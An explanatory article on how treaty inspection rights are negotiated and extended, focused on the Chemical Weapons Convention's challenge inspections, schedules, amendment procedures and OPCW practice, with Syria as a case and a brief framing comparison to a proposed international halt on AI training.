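# Treaty inspection rights negotiated before or after entry into force: chemical weapons, nuclear safeguards and a halt to AI training

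## What verification obligations are and how treaties acquire them

Governments that agree to give up a weapon or limit a dangerous technology also have to decide how to verify compliance. They can write the inspectors' rights in full before the treaty takes effect, or begin with modest rights and strengthen them later. Negotiators completed the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, five years before it took effect. Governments introduced nuclear inspections in the 1950s and have extended them several times since, notably in 1997. Governments negotiating an AI halt, an international agreement to stop AI training above an agreed size, would face the same choice.

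A verification obligation is a state's legal duty to make declarations, admit inspectors or accept monitoring, so that others can check its compliance. It begins to apply at entry into force, the date from which a treaty binds the states that have ratified it (formally accepted it, usually after approval at home). Many treaties contain no such duty. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight they provide for, and nearly 40 percent have none. Others provide only for consultation, or for reports that nobody checks. In the strictest group, an independent body has access and can confirm what states report. The analysis was done in a two-day research sprint, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution.

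Two organisations run the best-known inspection systems of that strictest kind. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention and employs its inspectors. All member states vote in its Conference, and an Executive Council of 41 members supervises the work between sessions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors work under safeguards agreements between the agency and states, and a Board of Governors drawn from its members oversees their work.

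### What inspectors check, and how

Verification usually starts with a declaration, a state's own report of its relevant materials, sites and activities. This gives inspectors something to check, as a tax return does for a tax office. But a state that is cheating will leave things out. Activity that a state was required to report but didn't is called undeclared activity.

Routine inspections are regular visits to declared sites to check the state's declaration, and they imply no accusation. The inspectors look at equipment and records, take samples, and compare what they find with what the state reported. Routine inspections are poorly suited to finding sites the state never declared.

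Some inspections are prompted by suspicion and take place even though no visit was due. Arms control has two main kinds, which differ in who requests them. In a challenge inspection, one member state suspects another of a violation and requests a short-notice inspection there, at a declared or undeclared place. In a special inspection, which belongs to nuclear safeguards, the IAEA itself requests additional access because it finds its information insufficient.

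A state that complies fully may still have honest reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from parts of a building, such as protecting trade secrets or unrelated military equipment. Managed access is the set of rules that lets it shield those things while still showing that it complies. Under the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation.

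### Rights, procedures and technical values

Inspection rules exist at three levels, and negotiators can fix each of them at a different time.

An inspection right determines which places inspectors may legally demand to inspect, at whose request, with how much notice and with what tools. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, any member state may request a challenge inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory, and the inspected state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team's planned arrival in the country.

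An inspection procedure is the set of steps inspectors follow to exercise that right. For a challenge inspection, the requesting state draws a perimeter around the suspect site. The inspected state has 24 hours from the team's arrival in the country to accept that perimeter or propose another that encloses it, and must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of arrival. The two sides may then negotiate the boundary for up to 72 more hours, while the inspectors log and film the vehicles that leave. The inspected state must give the inspectors access inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival.

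A technical value is a number or a list that a rule depends on. For example, thiodiglycol, an industrial chemical that can be made into mustard gas, is on Schedule 2, one of the Convention's three lists of monitored chemicals. A state must declare any plant site that makes, processes or consumes more than 1 tonne of it in a year, but routine inspections begin only above 10 tonnes. A site that handles 5 tonnes must therefore be declared, but the OPCW has no right to inspect it routinely on account of that chemical.

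The threshold for inspection can therefore matter as much as the right to inspect. If the negotiators had set it at 100,000 tonnes, the right to inspect such plants would have remained in the text but would have applied to hardly any of them. Calling a value "technical" does not show whether postponing it is harmless or leaves the main decision for later. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose negotiators settled far more in advance than most, left some matters for member states to approve afterwards, including the list of equipment that inspectors may bring, the model agreements for inspecting individual facilities, and the guidelines on when a chemical is too diluted to need declaring.

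### Five legal routes for adding obligations

A treaty normally creates duties only for states that consent to them. This principle underlies the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that codifies how states make, interpret and change treaties. Most of the Convention's amendment rules are defaults that negotiators may replace in their own treaty. The rules they choose largely determine how far a later majority can bind a reluctant state.

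**Formal amendment** changes the text of the treaty. Under the default rules, every party may take part in the negotiation, but the amendment binds only the parties that accept it. A state that objects keeps its old obligations, so two versions of the treaty operate side by side. Some treaties set different rules. The UN Charter can be amended for every member by two thirds of the membership, if that includes all five permanent members of the Security Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one negative vote defeats an amendment. Arrangements that bind objectors are rare. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental treaties, found that only 30 of 491 procedures let a majority change the treaty without allowing the minority to opt out and remain members on the old terms.

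A **separate protocol** is a new agreement attached to an existing treaty, and each state decides whether to join. States that want stricter inspections can adopt one without the other parties' consent, provided that it leaves those parties' rights intact and does not undermine the original treaty's purpose. A state that objects can stay out and takes on no new obligations. The IAEA's 1997 Additional Protocol, which widened nuclear inspections, is voluntary in this way. The drawback is that the states others most want to inspect may be the least inclined to join.

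Many treaties also have a **simplified procedure** for technical changes, so that adding a chemical or revising a threshold does not require a full round of ratifications. States consent to the procedure when they join, and it can then bind them to changes they oppose. The clearest case followed the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Convention's schedules did not list. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list, on 16 October 2018. Russia made its own proposal. According to CBW Events, which reports on chemical and biological weapons meetings, the Executive Council adopted the three countries' proposal in January 2019 and declined to adopt the Russian one in February.

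A single objection within 90 days sends such a recommendation to the full Conference, where two thirds of the states voting can decide the matter if consensus fails. On 9 April Russia objected to the first outcome and Burundi to the second. The Conference then approved changes from both sides by consensus in November, as the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms, and they took effect for every member state in June 2020. The changes also added obligations. According to Chemistry World, using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal whether or not it was listed, but the listing gave the OPCW the right to monitor the chemicals.

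A treaty's governing body can also take a decision or adopt a new interpretation without amending the text. The IAEA's Board of Governors did so in the early 1990s, when it read existing safeguards agreements as covering undeclared nuclear material. The OPCW's Conference took a more contentious decision on 27 June 2018. *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) gave the organisation the task of identifying who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, as Sanders-Zakre (2018) reported in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. The British draft passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. It needed two thirds of the members "present and voting", a count that left out abstentions. The 82 votes were 77 percent of those cast for or against, but would have been only 62 percent, short of two thirds, if abstentions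 had counted.

States that vote against such a decision cannot stop the OPCW's staff from doing the new work, because the staff answer to the Conference. It is harder to show that the decision places new obligations on those states. In the *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), the head of the Russian delegation declared his country's "categorical disagreement". Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, later agreements and later practice count towards the meaning of a treaty when they establish that the parties agree, which is hard to show when 24 states voted against. An outvoted state can argue that the majority has gone beyond the treaty, and refuse to cooperate on that ground.

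A binding **Security Council resolution** avoids this problem because its force comes from the Charter of the United Nations, not from an arms control treaty. Once the Council determines that a situation threatens the peace, it may order measures short of armed force, and all UN members have agreed in advance to carry out its decisions. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. It binds a state that objects, even one that never joined the treaty in question, and the duties it creates prevail over that state's other treaty commitments. The five veto holders can block resolutions against themselves and their friends, so this route serves to impose inspections on other countries.

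### The case for settling rights early and the case for adding them later

One argument for settling inspection rights before entry into force is bargaining leverage. Until a state ratifies, the others can withhold what it hopes to gain from the treaty, such as a rival's disarmament or access to trade. Once the treaty is running, the state already has those benefits and little reason to accept more inspectors without getting something in return. Early settlement also gives every member the same obligations, whereas some members may not accept later additions. *Treaty amendment procedures* cites the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, which began in 2001 with 12 prohibited substances. Of 20 later additions, China had accepted 11, India eight and Australia none. Negotiators who postpone inspection rights may also lose the chance to secure them. Wan and colleagues count 17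 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and they attribute the change to a political window that closed.

The argument for strengthening inspection rights later starts from the fact that negotiators cannot foresee every method of evasion or the instruments inspectors will have in ten years. Detailed rules written for one technology may fit its successor badly. After some years of work, inspectors can say which records were useful and where they were refused access. A treaty with modest rights is also quicker to conclude. It can bring in declarations and a working inspectorate during years that negotiators would otherwise spend arguing about perimeters, and a government that fears losing the chance of an agreement may prefer to sign what is available now. All of this assumes that the rights are eventually strengthened. *Treaty amendment procedures*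 found that environmental treaties with their own amendment rules averaged 1.42 amendments, while those without averaged 0.10, though this may be because governments write such rules into treaties they already expect to change.

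## The Chemical Weapons Convention: inspection rights written before signature

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war but left governments free to make and store it. From 1961, diplomats discussed a complete ban in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating forum in Geneva, and its predecessors. In 1983 they received a formal mandate to negotiate. From 1984 they kept a single shared draft, the "rolling text", showing what they had agreed and what remained open.

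For most of those years they could not agree on inspection. Western governments wanted international inspectors on site. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) recounts that the Soviet Union and its allies regarded national means of verification as the main tool and held that a government could turn down any request for an inspection. In 1982 the Soviet Union accepted regular international inspections of stockpile destruction, but not inspections that another state could demand.

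### From the American draft of 1984 to the Soviet change of 1987

In April 1984 the United States presented a complete draft treaty, which Vice President George Bush brought to Geneva. Under the draft, any member could request an inspection of another member's government facilities at 48 hours' notice, and the other government could not refuse. Smithson writes in *Still Rudderless* that the proposal shocked other countries. Arms control at that time relied on satellites and other intelligence, and the two superpowers did not carry out even routine inspections on each other's territory until mid-1988, under their treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

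The American offer required states to admit inspectors only to government and military facilities, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. A state could refuse an inspection of a purely private plant. This favoured countries with a large private chemical industry, so in 1986 the United States extended the duty to private facilities that supplied goods or services to a government. The Soviet Union wanted it to cover every private plant, including those that American companies owned abroad.

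American negotiators also wanted a panel of five states to decide whether a requested inspection could go ahead. Its members would have been the United States, the Soviet Union, one other Western country, one other socialist country and one neutral or non-aligned country. Most delegations, including most Western ones, called this discriminatory. The non-aligned member would often have held the deciding vote, and some delegates doubted that such a panel was compatible with inspections "anytime, anywhere". By September 1989 the head of the US delegation conceded that the idea had little support.

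Britain had meanwhile proposed a compromise on secrecy in 1986, under which a state with important security reasons for not opening a site fully could suggest an alternative. Delegates later mentioned partial access, photography and samples from the surroundings. The United States did not support the British version and proposed managed access instead.

In the second half of 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections at all facilities, which went further than the British proposal. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, connects the change with Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness. Officials were at first afraid to tell even the national leadership about the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, which strengthened Gorbachev's position against the defenders of secrecy. In 1987 the Soviet government invited delegates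 to its chemical weapons facility at Shikhany, near the Volga. Visitors came from about 50 states, although critics noted that the display omitted weapons known to exist.

Agreement on the principle did not settle who would decide when a state offered an alternative to full access and the other side found it inadequate, which Bernauer calls the "last word" problem. Most Western and socialist countries held that full access should follow unless the requesting state accepted the alternative. China and India leaned towards letting the inspectors decide. Some non-aligned countries wanted to refer the matter to the Executive Council, but their opponents feared that the Council would delay or vote on political grounds. Delegations from every group also worried that governments might request inspections to embarrass a rival or spy on its industry. They discussed quotas, and the Soviet Union suggested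 compensation for victims of such abuse.

### Trial inspections and the 1991 Gulf War

Negotiators tested the routine inspections while still writing the rules for them. In 1988 they decided on voluntary "national trial inspections", in which governments tested the draft procedures at chemical plants in their own countries. Many countries from all the political groups took part, and the negotiating committee reviewed the results in 1989.

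Other trials tested chemical sampling. Britain dismantled an experimental weapons plant at Nancekuke in Cornwall and found traces of the nerve agent sarin, even though about twenty years had passed and workers had twice cleaned the system with steam. Finland organised joint tests in which national laboratories examined samples of soil, air, water, paint and concrete, some containing warfare agents or their decay products. The laboratories reported a few false positives but, according to Moss, no false negatives. These results were good evidence that sampling could expose past production at a site inspectors had reached, but because the countries running the trials were inspecting themselves, the trials could not show how a government with something to hide would treat inspectors.

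In the Wyoming Memorandum of September 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union, the two largest possessors of chemical weapons, agreed to exchange data on their stocks and allowed each other up to five challenge inspections. Moss thinks this was probably the key step, since no worldwide treaty was practicable without them.

The war over Kuwait followed in 1991. Iraq had already used mustard gas against Iran and the Kurds, and after its defeat the UN Security Council made it accept international inspectors. Moss writes that the war had a "profound effect" on the Geneva talks. In the same year governments dropped the clause that had kept the negotiators from final drafting and told them to aim for agreement by 1992. Moss nevertheless gives most weight to the political changes in the Soviet Union. On inspection the chronology supports him, because Moscow had accepted challenge inspections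 without a right of refusal more than three years before the war. The war probably did more to speed up the end of the negotiation than to establish its central principle.

### The positions in June 1992

In June 1992 the chairman of the negotiating committee circulated a complete draft. Most articles recorded what delegations had already agreed, but he had to devise the compromise himself on a few. He described the competing positions in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). Some details of challenge inspections were still open.

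Delegations disagreed widely on how long a state should have to prepare before giving access. Some would concede only a few hours, others would have accepted 72 hours, a third group wanted 144, and there was even talk of six months. They also disagreed on how much access to give. Some wanted inspectors to go almost anywhere, with limits only in fairly exceptional situations. Others wanted full access subject to managed access. Still others would have let a state, in exceptional cases, offer only a flight over the site.

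They also disagreed about who could stop a request. Some thought the requesting state had a right to an inspection, and the OPCW's staff should carry it out without question. One group wanted the Executive Council to decide on each inspection by a two-thirds majority. Others thought the Council should be able to stop an inspection only by consensus.

In the final text, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all the Council's members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Neither the requesting nor the inspected state may take part in the decision.

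Stopping an inspection takes three quarters of the 41-member Council, or 31 votes. If both states involved have seats, 39 members can vote, and nine of them can prevent the Council from stopping the inspection by abstaining or failing to answer in time. If the rule had instead required two thirds in favour, the requesting state would have needed 28 supporters with all 41 members voting. The chairman defended the chosen rule as a way to uphold each state's right to an inspection while protecting others from plainly abusive requests.

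He left out quotas, which some delegations wanted as protection against too many requests. Opponents had argued that a yearly allowance might turn an exceptional measure into a normal one. He compromised on observers. The requesting state may send one only if the inspected state agrees, and the final report must record any refusal.

### The three schedules and routine inspection

The Convention's Verification Annex sets out the detailed rules for declarations and inspections. It binds members as fully as the main articles do. Its rules for industry depend on the three schedules of chemicals.

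Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin, VX and mustard gas, and some of the chemicals used to make them. These chemicals have little or no peaceful use. A state may produce small amounts for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, mostly at a single facility whose reaction vessels hold no more than 100 litres each. Inspectors use visits and on-site monitoring instruments to check that the total does not exceed 1 tonne. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare their production.

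Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may produce in bulk, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. A further class covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. These plants matter because some could switch to making weapons, especially those that already work with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

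The Annex as published by the OPCW sets these limits for routine inspection:

| Class of chemical | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 precursors, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
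| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Stricter limits apply to the toxic chemicals on Schedule 2. For BZ, an incapacitating agent, a state must declare any site that handles more than 1 kilogram, and inspections begin above 10 kilograms.

The inspectors' powers weaken as the chemicals become more common. At a Schedule 2 plant, they have a right to see the records they need to check that nobody has diverted the chemical. At a Schedule 3 plant, or one making unlisted chemicals, they see records only if the inspected state agrees that this would help. No site in any of these classes may receive more than two routine inspections a year. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals together, a country's yearly total may not exceed three plus 5 percent of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive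 up to eight inspections a year, and one with 340 or more can receive up to 20.

Negotiators agreed to some of the gaps. The Schedule 3 rules apply to factories that produce the chemicals, so a company that buys and uses phosgene does not have to declare its plant for that reason. The chairman acknowledged that many delegations had also questioned the high thresholds for inspection.

A chemical can be illegal as a weapon without being on a schedule, as the Novichoks were before they were listed. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical unless its purpose is permitted and its type and quantity fit that purpose. But if a state invents a new nerve agent, no schedule sets a threshold that would trigger routine inspections of the plant making it. Challenge inspections were meant to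 cover such cases.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

A government that suspects a violation may first ask the OPCW's Director-General, who heads the staff, whether a team is available. It then submits its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The request must describe the suspected violation and include the information on which the suspicion is based. The government can withhold the exact location until the Director-General needs it for the 12-hour notice to the inspected state. The Conference on Disarmament note describes this as a deliberate way to keep preparation time short.

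No inspector may be a national of the requesting or inspected state. The main deadlines run from the team's arrival at the point of entry, where it enters the country. Within 12 hours, the inspected state must begin recording all vehicles that leave the suspect area by land, air or water. It must respond to the requested perimeter within 24 hours, and the team must reach the site within 36 hours. If 72 hours of talks at the site end without agreement, the perimeter proposed by the inspected state becomes final.

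An inspected state that wins that argument still cannot remove a building from the inspection, because the 108-hour deadline for access applies to everything inside the perimeter originally requested. Including the 12 hours' notice, the state can have up to 120 hours, or five days, between the warning and the first access. That is between the 72 hours some delegations would have accepted and the 144 hours others wanted.

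During those days, the inspectors may use monitoring instruments and take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter, starting as soon as they reach it. They may also inspect departing vehicles under managed access, but they may not search people or private passenger cars as they leave. Someone could therefore leave with documents or a small container. Removing a production line would be much harder, and the traces at Nancekuke suggest that cleaning one would be difficult too.

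Most declared facilities have much less time. The inspected state must bring inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours of their arrival in the country, and the briefing and discussion of the inspection plan may take no more than three hours. The longest delay therefore applies to undeclared places, where a violation may be most likely. But an undeclared place might also be a military base that has nothing to do with chemical weapons and has never received an inspector, so several governments insisted on time to prepare.

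Once access begins, the inspection may last up to 84 hours, or longer if the inspected state agrees. The two sides negotiate which places the inspectors enter and what they do there. The inspected state may cover equipment, limit the number of buildings inspected, and restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products, which keeps unrelated industrial recipes secret. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It can answer questions about a covered object by lifting part of the cover, or about a closed room by letting an inspector look in from the entrance.

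Managed access therefore gives the inspected state considerable control, but also imposes duties. The state must allow as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches, a concern that also shaped the American draft in 1984. It may protect national security, but not as a pretext for concealing a violation. Wherever it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to offer another way to resolve the suspicion.

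Part X of the Annex, which contains these rules, does not specify who settles a dispute over access to a particular room, so the "last word" problem of 1989 remains unresolved inside the perimeter. Inspectors cannot force their way into a room, but they can report that they were refused entry, and the final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received.

The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. The inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days after the inspection ends and may ask for the removal of confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report is due within 30 days and goes to all members. The Executive Council then considers whether a violation occurred, whether the request was within the Convention's scope and whether the requesting state abused its right. If the request was abusive,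 the Council may consider making the requesting state pay some of the cost. If the Council finds further action necessary, it can recommend measures to the Conference of all member states. The Conference can suspend a member's rights and must bring particularly grave cases to the UN Security Council.

### What the negotiators left for later

The hardest question about industry was how far inspectors should go beyond the scheduled chemicals. Delegates summed up the rival plans as "deep and narrow", "broad and shallow" and "nothing beyond Schedule 3 facilities". The chairman concluded that nobody could settle such a practical matter in advance. He also thought it would be harmful to fall back on the least that everyone could accept.

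His solution separated declaration from inspection. Each state had to list its other chemical plants within 30 days of the Convention taking effect for that state. Inspections of those plants would begin only at the start of the fourth year after the treaty itself took effect on 29 April 1997, which meant the spring of 2000. In the third year the Director-General had to report on experience with the other industry inspections, and the Conference could then decide on a different course.

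Inspections would start unless the member states decided otherwise, so governments that disliked them could not stop them by prolonging the talks. The negotiators had already written the right to inspect, the notice period, the thresholds and the limits on access. They postponed the start of inspections and left open a few questions about how to choose the plants, such as how much weight to give members' suggestions.

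They also required the Conference, at its first special session to review the treaty's operation, to reconsider the rules for these plants as part of a comprehensive review of industry verification and to recommend improvements. Unlike the fourth-year start, this review had no automatic result. Its recommendations could not change the Annex by themselves, so any stronger inspection right would still have to go through the amendment rules.

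In February 1992, late in the negotiations, Russia's foreign minister told the negotiators that Russia could not guarantee the destruction of its chemical weapons within ten years, a deadline that everyone had previously accepted. The chairman's draft kept the deadline but allowed a slower start and let the Conference grant an extension. The Executive Council could recommend conditions, including specific verification measures, and a state with an extension would have to report every three months instead of once a year. Because Russia raised the problem before signature, the other governments could attach these conditions while Russia still wanted changes from them.

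### Article XV: two ways to change the rules

Negotiators had to reconcile two demands in Article XV, which covers amendments. Delegations refused to accept a "split regime", the Conference on Disarmament note's term for a system in which different states would have different duties, so any amendment had to take effect for all members at once. But many of the Convention's rules affect rights protected by national constitutions, and several governments insisted that their parliaments approve changes. Requiring every member to ratify each amendment would have met both demands but made the treaty practically impossible to amend.

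Under the full amendment procedure in the OPCW text, any member may propose an amendment, but only a special Amendment Conference can consider it. The conference meets if at least one third of the members tell the Director-General, within 30 days of the proposal's circulation, that they support further consideration. It cannot meet sooner than 60 days after circulation. A majority of all member states must vote in favour, and no state may vote against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify or accept the amendment. The amendment takes effect for all members, including those that abstained or stayed away, 30 days after the last of these states has done so. A government that wants its parliament to have a say must therefore attend and vote.

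The simplified procedure requires no ratification, but it applies only to administrative or technical changes to the annexes. All changes to the schedules of chemicals follow this procedure. After receiving a proposal, the Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it and the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. The recommendation stands unless a member objects within 90 days of receiving it. If a member does object, the Conference decides at its next session, as it did over the Novichoks. An approved change normally takes effect for all members 180 days after the Director-General notifies them.

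A large majority of delegations wanted this easier procedure for all the annexes, because the inspection rules had not been tested enough in practice. Others wanted to require ratification for most changes to the annexes, because inspections can affect civil rights. The delegations settled on a short list of exclusions from the easier procedure, covering all of Part X on challenge inspections, the definitions that relate only to those inspections, and two sections of the annex on confidential information. One of those sections deals with protecting sensitive installations during inspections.

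The rules on challenge inspections, the most contested inspection right, can therefore change only through the full amendment procedure, which a single negative vote can block. This prevents a majority from weakening the rules, but also from shortening the 108 hours, even if experience shows that the delay is too long. The current text includes three sets of changes made under Article XV: a paragraph on transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals from 1999, another on the conversion of former weapons plants from 2005, and the additions to Schedule 1 that took effect in 2020. Apart from any corrections of errors in 1994, Part X still reads as it did when governments signed the Convention in Paris in January 1993.

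## How the Convention's inspection rights have been used since 1997

Routine inspection has worked much as the negotiators planned. The American Chemical Society reports that by June 2014 the OPCW had carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries. Its inspectors had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared.

The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Inspectors went to 11 Schedule 1 sites, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 130 plants that produce unlisted organic chemicals. The negotiators had put off inspections of these plants until the fourth year, but they now make up nearly two thirds of the total.

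Member states decide how many inspections the OPCW carries out each year. They had set a target of 241, but the COVID-19 pandemic forced a reduction. The organisation planned 210 inspections for 2026 and a return to 241 in 2027. Inspectors seldom take samples at industrial plants. They planned six sampling missions for 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

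The OPCW also had to confirm that governments destroyed their existing weapons. States declared a total of 72,304 tonnes, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a World Federation of United Nations Associations guide for student delegates. Inspectors verified the destruction of the last declared stocks in July 2023. The Convention allowed ten years, with extensions to April 2012 at the latest, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Both countries admitted inspectors throughout. Japan is still destroying weapons that its army abandoned in China. By the end of January 2026, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items.

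These figures cover only what member states declared. Four countries remain outside the Convention, and inspectors have no right to enter them. Member states must declare the riot control agents they keep for police use, such as the tear gas CS, but they do not have to accept routine inspections of them. Using these agents as a method of warfare is illegal. Laboratories working for the OPCW have found CS in samples that Ukrainian investigators collected near the front line, but the OPCW cannot check whether either side reserves its stocks for police use.

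### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

In the 29 years since the Convention took effect, no member state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, though governments have had reasons to. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for inspectors to go there. Delegates argued for most of a decade over the rules on perimeters, deadlines and the Council's power to stop a request, and those rules have been tested only in exercises.

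The threat of an inspection did not make Syria comply after it joined the Convention in 2013. It kept undeclared weapons for eleven years while it was subject to challenge inspections and to broader access rights. At most, the threat has restrained governments with more to lose, which may comply because another state could expose them. This is hard to rule out because nobody can count violations that did not happen.

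A government may also fear that inspectors will find nothing. The accused state can have up to five days to prepare, and a clean report would help it deny the accusation. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a Syrian military base near Aleppo, but the cylinders had gone by the time inspectors arrived in January 2026. Officials told the inspectors that the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard. The government was cooperating, and the OPCW had asked it to leave everything in place. But elsewhere in Syria, inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels and found a chemical warfare agent. Contaminated soil and equipment are much harder to remove than portable objects, which can disappear in a few days.

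There is less direct evidence for fear of retaliation, because governments rarely explain in public why they did not request an inspection. A state that accuses a rival risks a request to inspect its own military bases. Rivals do copy each other's use of milder procedures. After the OPCW had made three technical assistance visits to Ukraine at Kyiv's request, Russia made its own request for assistance in July 2025, over a reported plan to use chemical weapons in Ukraine. This is consistent with a fear of retaliation but does not show that such fear has prevented a challenge inspection.

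The best-supported explanation is that governments prefer gentler procedures. The Convention lets a member ask another to clarify a suspicious situation. Benin, Chad and Mauritania, supported by Guinea-Bissau, did so in 2025 over allegations that chemical weapons had been used in Sudan's civil war. After the Salisbury attack of 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to test samples but did not request an inspection in Russia. In February 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent the Director-General a letter and a joint statement giving their conclusion that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with the toxin epibatidine. Russia replied with diplomatic notes.

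None of these procedures lets inspectors enter the accused state against its will. A technical assistance visit takes place in the country that asks for help, and a clarification consists of the accused government's own answers. The OPCW's staff also cannot act in place of reluctant governments. In March 2026 the Director-General told the Council that the staff had no authority to act on their own initiative over Sudan, and that nobody had sent a sufficiently substantiated request for further work.

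Some lawyers consider this restraint a mistake. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection after the attack on Douma on 7 April 2018, instead of launching airstrikes a week later. It also questions the choice of one target. A challenge inspection would have had a clear legal basis, which the article says the strikes lacked. But it would probably have added little to the inspectors' formal rights, because Syria already had to admit them to any site.

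### How American law narrows the agreed rights

Inspectors' treaty rights also depend on the law of the country they are inspecting. In 1998, Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which put the Convention into American law with two significant restrictions.

The Act allows the President to refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States by finding that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The Convention has no such exception, and governments are supposed to protect their secrets through managed access. Under the law of treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach, so a refusal could be legal in the United States and still violate the Convention. There is no public record of a President using this power.

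The Act also forbids sending any sample collected during an inspection to a laboratory outside the United States. The Verification Annex allows inspectors to send samples away when they cannot analyse them on site, and the Director-General chooses the laboratories from a list of those that have passed the OPCW's tests. Some of these are American, so the samples could still be analysed, but laboratories in the inspected country would then decide whether that country had broken the treaty. For the samples from Ukraine, by contrast, the Director-General selected two laboratories that worked independently of each other.

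Congress was worried about trade secrets, and the Senate had already made ratification in 1997 conditional on a warrant requirement. If the owner of a site refuses consent to a challenge inspection, American officials must first obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. This requirement reflects the same constitutional concern that had shaped the American draft of 1984. An American judge might not accept a foreign government's suspicion as probable cause, and the Convention's deadlines would still apply during the hearing.

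Other governments can cite these US restrictions as a precedent. Negotiators in Geneva had specified the inspection rights in great detail, but every member then had to write a law to carry them out, and the other members had no vote on that law.

### Syria: the access rights of 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened airstrikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Convention on 14 September.

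The Convention's usual timetable was too slow for Syria, which was at war, but under Article IV the Executive Council decides the order of destruction and the verification procedures for states that join after 2007. The OPCW (2025) cites this provision as the basis for Syria's terms. The Executive Council set those terms on 27 September 2013. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2118 the same day, which made Syria's cooperation binding under the UN Charter as well.

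Together the two decisions went further than the Convention. Syria had to give inspectors immediate and unfettered access to all sites, and to any person the OPCW had grounds to consider important to its work. Inspectors could also visit any place that another member identified as part of the weapons programme, unless the Director-General found the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. On paper these rights were stronger than those in a challenge inspection, because there was no perimeter to negotiate and no 108-hour wait.

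By mid-2014 Syria had handed over its declared chemicals, which other countries destroyed, and inspectors later confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities it had declared. To investigate the undeclared part of the programme, the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team in 2014, which compared Syria's account with samples, documents and interviews. The team identified 26 outstanding issues and resolved only seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of warfare agents and munitions.

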